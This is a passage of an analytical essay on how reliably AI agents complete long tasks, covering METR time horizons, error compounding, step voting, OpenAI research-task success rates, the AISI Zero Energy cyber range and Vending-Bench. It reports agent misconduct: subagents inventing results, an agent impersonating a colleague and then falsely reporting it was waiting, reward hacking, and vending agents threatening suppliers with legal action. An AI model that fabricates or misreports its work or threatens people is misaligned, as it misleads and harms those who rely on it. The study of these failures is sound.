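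Zhao applied this test to METR's public records of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, the evidence suggested a rising one. That evidence was weaker in the newer release and disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. Zhao also cites a simpler calculation by Merlet Echavarría of how much the 50% horizon shrinks if an agent must succeed four times out of four. It would shrink fourfold under a constant hazard, but on average it shrank by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4.

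The test relies on the assumption that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one, which cannot be checked with METR's data. If long tasks are harder per minute than short ones, the same pattern would appear even if the agent did not change during the task. Separating these two explanations would take experiments that vary the length of a single task.

The overall curve is enough to predict how often an agent will succeed across a mixed set of tasks, but what the 6% in the table means depends on what explains the curve. If the 6% comes from differences between tasks, the agent would complete a few kinds of 270-hour project fairly dependably and almost never complete the others, however often it tried. Some evidence supports this explanation. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs of one METR task all succeeded or all failed. If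 the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors are independent, using a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge could not explain a model's failures. They gave the model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total.

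All but the two smallest models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is much higher than the first-turn rate, so the error rate evidently rose as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. They scored each turn by whether the model had added correctly to its previous total, so an old mistake did not automatically make a later answer wrong. When the record contained no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more often the models made new mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from pretraining, because after a long series of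 wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation. Larger models coped better with long records but were no less susceptible to their own errors.

When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. The scaffold also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models approach each turn afresh.

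Another test measured how many additions a model could perform in a single turn at 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, both with written reasoning. Without it, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six.

It is hard to tell how much self-conditioning affects agents doing real work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent tests and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which asks a general assistant to find information, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of simulated household tasks. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. The effect is probably weaker now that leading agents usually reason before they act.

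In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found that the error rate of agents using tools rose during a task, though none of the nine models tested was close to the frontier. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each one. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with 4 links, 67% of the time with 8 and 27% of the time with 16. If the error rate per link had stayed constant after 8 links, it would have succeeded 45% of the time with 16. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87% with 8 links to 13% with 16, when a constant error rate would have given 76%. The success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 trials for each, but a drop as large as Qwen's is unlikely to be chance.

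Across all the long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal nevertheless reports that a constant-hazard curve fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. That comparison included only a straight line and a sudden cliff as alternatives, not a gradually rising hazard.

Removing old material from the record can keep earlier errors from causing new ones. This worked in the addition task, where the model needed only the latest total. But when Mittal shortened the record, success fell faster as the tasks got longer, apparently because the models lost earlier work that they still needed. Deleting only the mistakes can also do harm. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) considers an agent whose mistake has changed its environment. If an agent has overwritten a file and the scaffold removes that action from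 the record, the file is still wrong, but the agent can no longer see why.

Adding text to a model's context can also cause errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) put a block of irrelevant text before each step of a task for Qwen3-8B, a small model. In every trial, the model lost track of a counter it had to carry from step to step, though it handled the content of each step about as well as before.

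### Noticing and repairing mistakes

An agent can complete much longer tasks if it repairs its mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake at 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten before they do lasting damage. Its fatal error rate is then 0.1% per step, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it fixed none. If it fixed 99 out of 100, it could handle tasks ten times longer with the same success rate, even if it made mistakes just as often.

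Models differ greatly in how well they recover from errors. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) recorded what happened after agents made an error in business spreadsheet tasks. In the financial modelling tasks where the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 made at least one error, it fixed an error 47% of the time, but only 9% of its final spreadsheets were fully correct. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 50% and 45%. MiniMax usually corrected the immediate problem but left the rest of its solution wrong. It also made errors in more tasks, 62% to 88% depending on the category, compared with 16% to 67% for Opus.

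Many repairs happen quickly and locally. *MASIF* (2026) catalogued local errors in systems of several cooperating agents. The agent that made the error corrected it in the same turn or immediately afterwards in 20% of cases, and worked around it in another 14%.

Agents correct their errors best when they get outside evidence, such as an error message from their code. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models asked to check their own reasoning without such evidence do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. In the addition task, Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck the whole running total at every turn. This helped one family of models early on, but the checks soon filled the models' space for text. The reasoning models gained almost nothing, and some made arithmetic errors while checking.

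The survey also describes a proposed explanation in which stronger models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may lie deeper in the structure of the reasoning, where a model checking its own work is least likely to find them. If so, self-correction without outside evidence could become less useful as models improve.

Agents can also ignore evidence in front of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to someone else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

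The researchers used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs from six systems of cooperating agents. The first error that led to the failure came a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared in the record before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

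These figures cannot show how often agents notice a mistake and go on to succeed, because the study includes only runs that failed. The early errors are easier to interpret, although two things can make them seem earlier than they were. The annotators looked for the earliest fault, and an agent that spends 81 turns waiting makes the run longer, so its mistake can fall earlier as a share of the run. If the decisive mistake often happens near the start, an agent can appear to work normally long after its project has failed.

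Going back to a saved point would not always help either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### Splitting a task and voting on each step

Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts by adding redundancy. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They split a task into the smallest possible steps and gave each one to several fresh agents. Once an answer led every other by *k* votes, the system passed it on to the next step.

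Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p* and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. For any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence has exactly *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it gives the odds that the vote picks the right answer. For agents that are right 99% of the time, the odds are 99 to 1 with a required lead of one vote, about 9,800 to 1 with a lead of two, and about 970,000 to 1 with a lead of three.

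If a task has *n* steps, the chance of getting all of them right is:

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>−*n*</sup>

With a lead of one vote, the chance of getting every step right is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, which is effectively zero for a million steps at 99% reliability. A lead of three raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of four raises it to about 99%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs a lead just one or two votes larger.

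Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Their system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and required a lead of three votes. It completed the puzzle without an error. Earlier experiments had found that leading reasoning models working alone usually failed beyond five or six disks, or a few dozen moves.

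The small steps are essential because an agent that had to produce 100 moves at a time would be much less likely to get them all right, and the system would have to sample many more answers. If agents are 99% reliable per move, the total cost would be about 2.7 times higher with 100 moves per agent and about 23,000 times higher with 1,000, according to the researchers' formula.

Voting also requires errors to be reasonably independent. If most agents make the same mistake, voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues found that an unusually long or badly formatted answer was a sign of confusion. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The system discarded overlong or badly formatted answers and asked again, which greatly reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.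 Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' addition task, where taking the majority answer at each turn barely helped Gemma3 12B, a small Google model. One likely reason is that the voters all received the same growing record, including any earlier mistakes, while each agent in the Hanoi system received only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.

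At least for tasks of this kind, the Hanoi result contradicts the premise that an AI can overcome its error rate only with a better model. The model was small, and its weights never changed. But the puzzle suits the method unusually well. The researchers supplied a strategy that gives exactly one correct move at every point, the whole state of the puzzle fits into a few lines of text, and answers are easy to compare. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could also solve it, and that they were testing whether models can carry out a plan, not come up with one.

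An intrusion into a computer network has few of these properties. The attacker does not know the steps in advance, may have several reasonable commands to choose from at any point, and cannot see the whole situation. Agents could still vote on or directly test the parts that have a definite answer, such as whether a program does what it should. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to extend the method by having agents propose ways to split a problem and vote on the proposals. They report promising early results, though so far only on multiplying large numbers.

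## Measured success rates on long tasks

Most long projects, unlike the Towers of Hanoi, have no known solution, so only measurement can show how often the best agents finish them. The figures from 2026 are hard to reconcile. METR found that public models can complete half of its test tasks even when the tasks would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Inside OpenAI, agents working without help finished fewer than half of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours.

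### How METR measures a time horizon

METR needs to know how long each task takes a person and how often the agent succeeds at it. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to provide the human times. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and they work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

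An agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. A program scores the attempts. METR's staff also look for reward hacking, in which a model gets the points by exploiting a flaw in the test, and they rescore those runs. Finally, METR fits its log-logistic curve to the results, with both of the adjustable numbers:

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

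As before, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Success is 80% when (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup> equals one quarter, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/*β*</sup>. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 50% horizon of 59 minutes and 80% horizon of 15 minutes correspond to a *β* of about 1, which makes the 80% horizon about a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller *β* makes the curve flatter and the two horizons further apart. At a *β* of 0.66, the 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon.

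An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR bases its task lengths on the time taken by contractors who, like new employees or freelancers, have not seen the project before. Someone who has worked on the same code for years could often finish much faster, so METR expects its task lengths to overstate the time such a person would need.

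### From one hour to 27 hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the measure. METR has since revised its tasks and re-estimated the results for some older models. The table gives the revised figures.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
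| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In January 2026, METR had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or longer, and it had timed people on only five of those 31. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks.

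METR needed longer tasks and had them by November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On most of the coding and optimisation tasks, models matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

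An increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 works out to a doubling about every 4.2 months, though the two figures come from different tasks and are not exactly comparable. The original paper found a slower doubling time of seven months for models from 2019 to 2025. Some of the difference depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, the doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, with no change in the models.

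Forecasters who follow this closely have also had trouble predicting it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The estimate for Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, quite close to the original forecast.

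### What could be wrong with the estimates

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of people. If these people worked unusually fast or slowly, every horizon would be off. ErnestScribbler (2026), a LessWrong contributor, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also ignores failed human attempts when it averages the times, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

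The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias without more data from METR. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easier ones, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

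Witkin's other complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. The tasks are scored automatically, have loose resource limits, and rarely penalize mistakes. In a real codebase, passing the tests is only part of the job. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted some real software issues, and its solutions passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. Reviewers who read the code found that much of what had passed was not fit to merge, for reasons such as missing documentation or too few tests.

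In November, METR tested models on some tasks that call for judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results come from late 2026, so they can't be explained by the use of old models.

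### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. The estimate has the advantage of being based on work that people actually wanted done.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that consisted of monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that required inference code. A Russian article on the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims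 AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Nobody timed a person doing these tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title as the November one, describes how the company produced its first set of figures. An AI agent classified each task's outcome from the evidence it found, and the company sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. The company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It changed some of the method for November, but the figures are still estimates, not counts of verified successes.

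Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can change the measured success rate considerably. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, 20 have unclear outcomes, and it succeeds at 37 of the other 80. The published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37%, if the agent failed all the unclear tasks, to 57%, if it succeeded at all of them. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

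The September report also found that between January and July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A researcher who steers an agent a little can get far more out of it than its unaided success rate suggests. This may be why OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern" that could, under human direction, do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

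OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the improvement since March. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, the overall success rate would be 52%. If researchers learned what agents are good at and shifted to three-quarters monitoring, the rate would rise to about 66% with the same model. The published figures could also understate progress, because people who trust their agents more may hand them harder work. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and more demanding tasks over time, but this doesn't show how tasks changed within each length group.

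Google has published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but it covers only one period. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reads the chart as showing that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes.

### Do benchmarks overstate real work thirtyfold?

Naam bases his case on the gap between real horizons and the much longer ones on METR's chart. At 80% success, his figures for the real horizon are nine minutes for Google and about 16 minutes for OpenAI. He estimates the corresponding benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For the models that METR has measured, the 80% horizon has doubled with about every five points on that index. This conversion gives a benchmark horizon of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real one, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times the real one. The original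 *AI 2027* scenario, a widely read forecast of rapid automation, overshot by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap arises because METR's contractors are slower than people who already know the code. A job that takes a contractor ten hours might take the person who wrote the code one hour, and Naam mentions an estimate that the difference can be as much as tenfold. He thinks this difference was foreseeable and doesn't explain the whole gap. Dividing 33 by ten still leaves a factor of about three.

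Real requests can also be ambiguous or impossible, and METR tries to exclude such requests from its tests. This matters a great deal at an 80% success rate. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall, but only 59% to succeed on 50%. Naam's 16-minute figure for OpenAI already includes a correction for such requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The correction is uncertain, but he finds that it doesn't change his conclusions much.

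A more serious problem is that Naam compares the two datasets at the success rate where they differ most. OpenAI's success rates fall rather slowly as tasks get longer. The longer group of tasks takes roughly twice as much work as the shorter one, which under a constant hazard would have cut the success rate from 46% to 21%, but it fell only to 35%. Treating the groups as tasks of about three and six hours and fitting the kind of curve METR uses gives a *β* of 0.66, a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of around 17 minutes. The 80% figure agrees well with Naam's, although he used more data and a correction. At 50%, however, METR's horizon of 27 hours is only about 12 times OpenAI's, and a tenfold difference between contractors and experts would account for most of that gap.

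This rough calculation uses two points on a curve, and it can't show that the contractor problem is that large. It does suggest that "30 times" applies to a particular level of reliability and not to agents in general. An attacker who can tolerate failures may need much less than 80% reliability.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The slowdown is less obvious at 50%. The same curve, fitted to the March rates, gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes, which would mean it doubled about every five months up to October. A Weibull curve gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to METR's. Changes in the mix of delegated work could bias either estimate. If real horizons do keep doubling every few months, a thirtyfold gap is a delay of about two years, which matters for forecasts but is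 not much of a permanent limit.

### Six days of open-ended research

These figures are weak evidence about projects in which the agent has to work out for itself what a good result would be. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on such projects using what they call shadow evaluations. They found two research teams with papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The agent received each paper's central question and had to answer it without seeing the paper. The human authors then graded its work as if reviewing it for the conference.

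One question concerned the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data entering a certain kind of model have drifted from what it was built to handle. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for chips, its own machine and open web access. They had five days, which the researchers extended to six when the agents submitted drafts but rated their own work below the required standard.

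The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale of one to six, the first got a two and the second a one. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

The agents did better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the scaffold. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated parts of the work, invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check them and caught all five cases. This is a better record of correcting errors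 than most of the studies in the last section found, but the papers still failed.

The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. The persona agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small experiments that could not show whether the ideas would work. They then had other AI systems review their drafts. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds and raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but neither started again.

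Both agents had plenty of budget left to start again. The persona agent used just over a third of its model budget and the other about 40%, although they could check what remained at any time and were encouraged to spend it. One declared the project complete seven hours before a deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents are poor at estimating how much they can do in an hour because they learned from data about people, who work at a very different speed.

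To test whether the model or the scaffold had caused the problems, the team repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Unlike the earlier agent, this one spent money too quickly. It used the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars for the writing. The paper again contained no new contribution.

Two questions and a handful of runs are a small basis for any general claim. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own approach to compare them with. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their known position in the debate about self-improvement could have influenced how they ran the study, and they recruited some collaborators who disagreed with them. I doubt that bias explains the grades, because some of the faults, such as exceeding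 the page limit, are easy to check. But the agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results.

The range of models tested is a bigger concern. Kirgis and colleagues published in August, before GPT-6 Astra came out, and they couldn't properly test the strongest Claude model because Anthropic had deliberately limited what it could do in frontier AI research.

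### A network that fell every time

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours to solve a hacking test that earlier models could not. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building the test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which was meant to be its hardest. It had stronger defences than the institute's earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

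In December, AISI announced that two models had solved its hardened cyber range. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

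Conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. Automated protection was running, but no human or AI security team was there to respond. The network was small and had no real users. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity agency, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation.

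Even so, 23 successes out of 23 are hard to reconcile with the idea that errors must make a long operation fail. If the true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be less than 5%. All the runs took place on the same network, so they don't show how the models would do on others. Models often either always succeed or always fail at a given task, and Zero Energy fits that pattern. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a wider range of security challenges on real software and hardware. The model succeeded 63% of the time on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, and never on the hardest group.

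The budget probably helped as well. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that its own time horizon for security tasks, at 80% reliability, was doubling every 4.7 months. For that estimate, the institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. A horizon measured under such a tight limit may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent can do when its owner is willing to spend $168.

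### Does clear feedback explain the difference?

The hacking agents may have succeeded where the research agents failed because they knew what success looked like. Zero Energy had a single goal that an agent could check, and the agent could answer most of its questions along the way by seeing whether an action had the expected effect on the network. The institute describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments and combining what they learned from different systems. These are research skills, and the research agents used them too, but their reviewers could only tell them that a paper was weak, which did little to help them find a better idea.

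Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction than to coding or mathematics, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong. Similarly, METR found that models had long time horizons on tasks with checkable results but produced no useful designs for new evaluations.

But the models also differed, since Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did the research, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor solved the network. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model that took both tests, failed both, so a clear goal was evidently not enough for it. Difficulty still matters a lot, even when an agent can tell whether it has succeeded. GPT-6 Astra failed most of Irregular's challenges above the easy level, although they also had concrete goals. At OpenAI, agents did worst at inference code, which is presumably easier to test than many of the questions they answered well.

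Giving GPT-6.2 Astra one of the shadow evaluations would test the explanation better. If it failed as Opus 4.8 did, the lack of clear feedback would be a much more likely cause. If it wrote a good paper, a few months of progress would explain most of the contrast.

For an attacker, the consequences of a failed attempt may matter as much as how clear the feedback is. An agent in Zero Energy could make a mistake, see that it had failed and try something else, with no consequence except using more tokens. METR's tasks also let agents recover from mistakes in this way. In a network with an alert security team, a failed attempt could expose the agent, and neither test measures how often it would get a second try.

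## What agents do when left running for days or weeks

When GPT-6.2 Astra reached the end of the simulated network it broke into, anything it had forgotten or recorded wrongly stopped mattering. An agent that runs a shop or manages someone's email has no such endpoint, so its mistakes from one week are still there the next. It has to keep its records and money in order and keep track of its purpose.

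An agent left running for days or weeks can lose track of the facts, for instance by treating an order as delivered while it is still in transit. It can also have the facts right but lose track of the goal, as when an agent running a shop gives away stock to please customers. Or it can persist in a plan that cannot work, such as emailing a support desk that doesn't exist. Better records would help with the first problem, but they would do little for an agent that has the right cost figures and still gives the stock away.

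### How an agent remembers

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent that runs for weeks produces far more than that. Since its weights don't change, the agent loses whatever falls outside the window unless the scaffold brings it back. The simplest scaffolds drop the oldest text. Others use compaction, in which the model summarises the record so far and continues from the summary. Many also let the agent keep notes in files it can reread.

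OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold for personal assistants, combines several of these methods. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how an OpenClaw agent keeps daily logs and a curated file of long-term memories, all of which it can search. Before the scaffold compresses the context, it prompts the agent to save anything important. Other files hold the agent's personality and operating instructions, which the model receives on every turn. The agent can edit all of these files, including the instructions.

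An agent's notes can preserve a mistake as easily as a fact. Suppose an agent orders drinks and the supplier's email gives Tuesday as the delivery date. On Tuesday morning, the agent notes that the drinks have arrived, without checking. A week later, the email is no longer in the agent's context window. Only the note is left, and it doesn't show that the agent merely inferred the delivery. The agent plans its next orders as if the drinks were in stock and repeats the claim in its next summary. If a worker then reports that the shelves are empty, the agent may suspect theft or a software fault rather than question its note.

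Counting the stock would show the true amount, but the agent has little reason to count it when its notes already contain a figure. An agent can also take notes and never use them, which leaves it no better off than one that takes none.

### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents, built one of the first tests of this kind of work, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). It put models in charge of a simulated vending machine, with $500 in cash and a $2 daily fee. The agent had to find wholesalers, order by email, set prices and instruct a second agent, which stood in for a human worker, to stock the machine and collect the money. Each of these tasks is easy. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, which took five to ten hours of real time and could cover more than 200 simulated days.

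The agent received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes in a scratchpad and two databases. Each model did the task five times, and one person did it once, for five hours. Net worth includes cash and unsold stock.

| Who ran the machine | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
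| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Person | $844 | $844 | still selling at the end |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the person on average. In its best run it identified that it sold more at weekends, but in its worst run it sold nothing.

Most of the collapses began with the same small mistake. On the morning of the delivery date, the agent assumed that the goods had arrived and told the second agent to stock the machine, although the delivery might come later that day. The second agent reported that the items weren't there, a problem that waiting a few hours would have solved.

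In Sonnet's worst run, the agent searched for a support team that didn't exist and then declared the business closed. The $2 fee kept coming out of its account, and after losing $24 it reported an "automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It answered the scaffold's repeated prompts to continue by saying that the business was dead.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It emailed the supplier every day, threatening legal action with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. The worst-performing o3-mini agent began describing its actions in words instead of using the required format, and failed to use a tool for about 1,300 messages.

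These runs started with a factual error, but most of the damage came from the agents persisting in it. They could have checked the stock again on any day with almost no effort. Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover that way in one run. It had announced that its business had failed and later started writing a story about a despairing agent. More than 800 messages after giving up, it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine, and it started selling again.

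Backlund and Petersson doubted that full memory explained the failures. Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. When they tried different memory sizes with GPT-4o mini, the agents with more memory did worse. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.17 between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped. Without one unusual model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is about 0.8. Even the higher figure wouldn't prove that full memory caused the failures, because an agent that uses many messages per simulated day takes fewer days both to fill its memory and to reach the end of its run.

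Notes made less difference than one might expect. Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day, including whether the day had gone well, but never looked up any of them.

### A real shop at Anthropic

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the idea with real goods. They put Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout iPad. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesalers.

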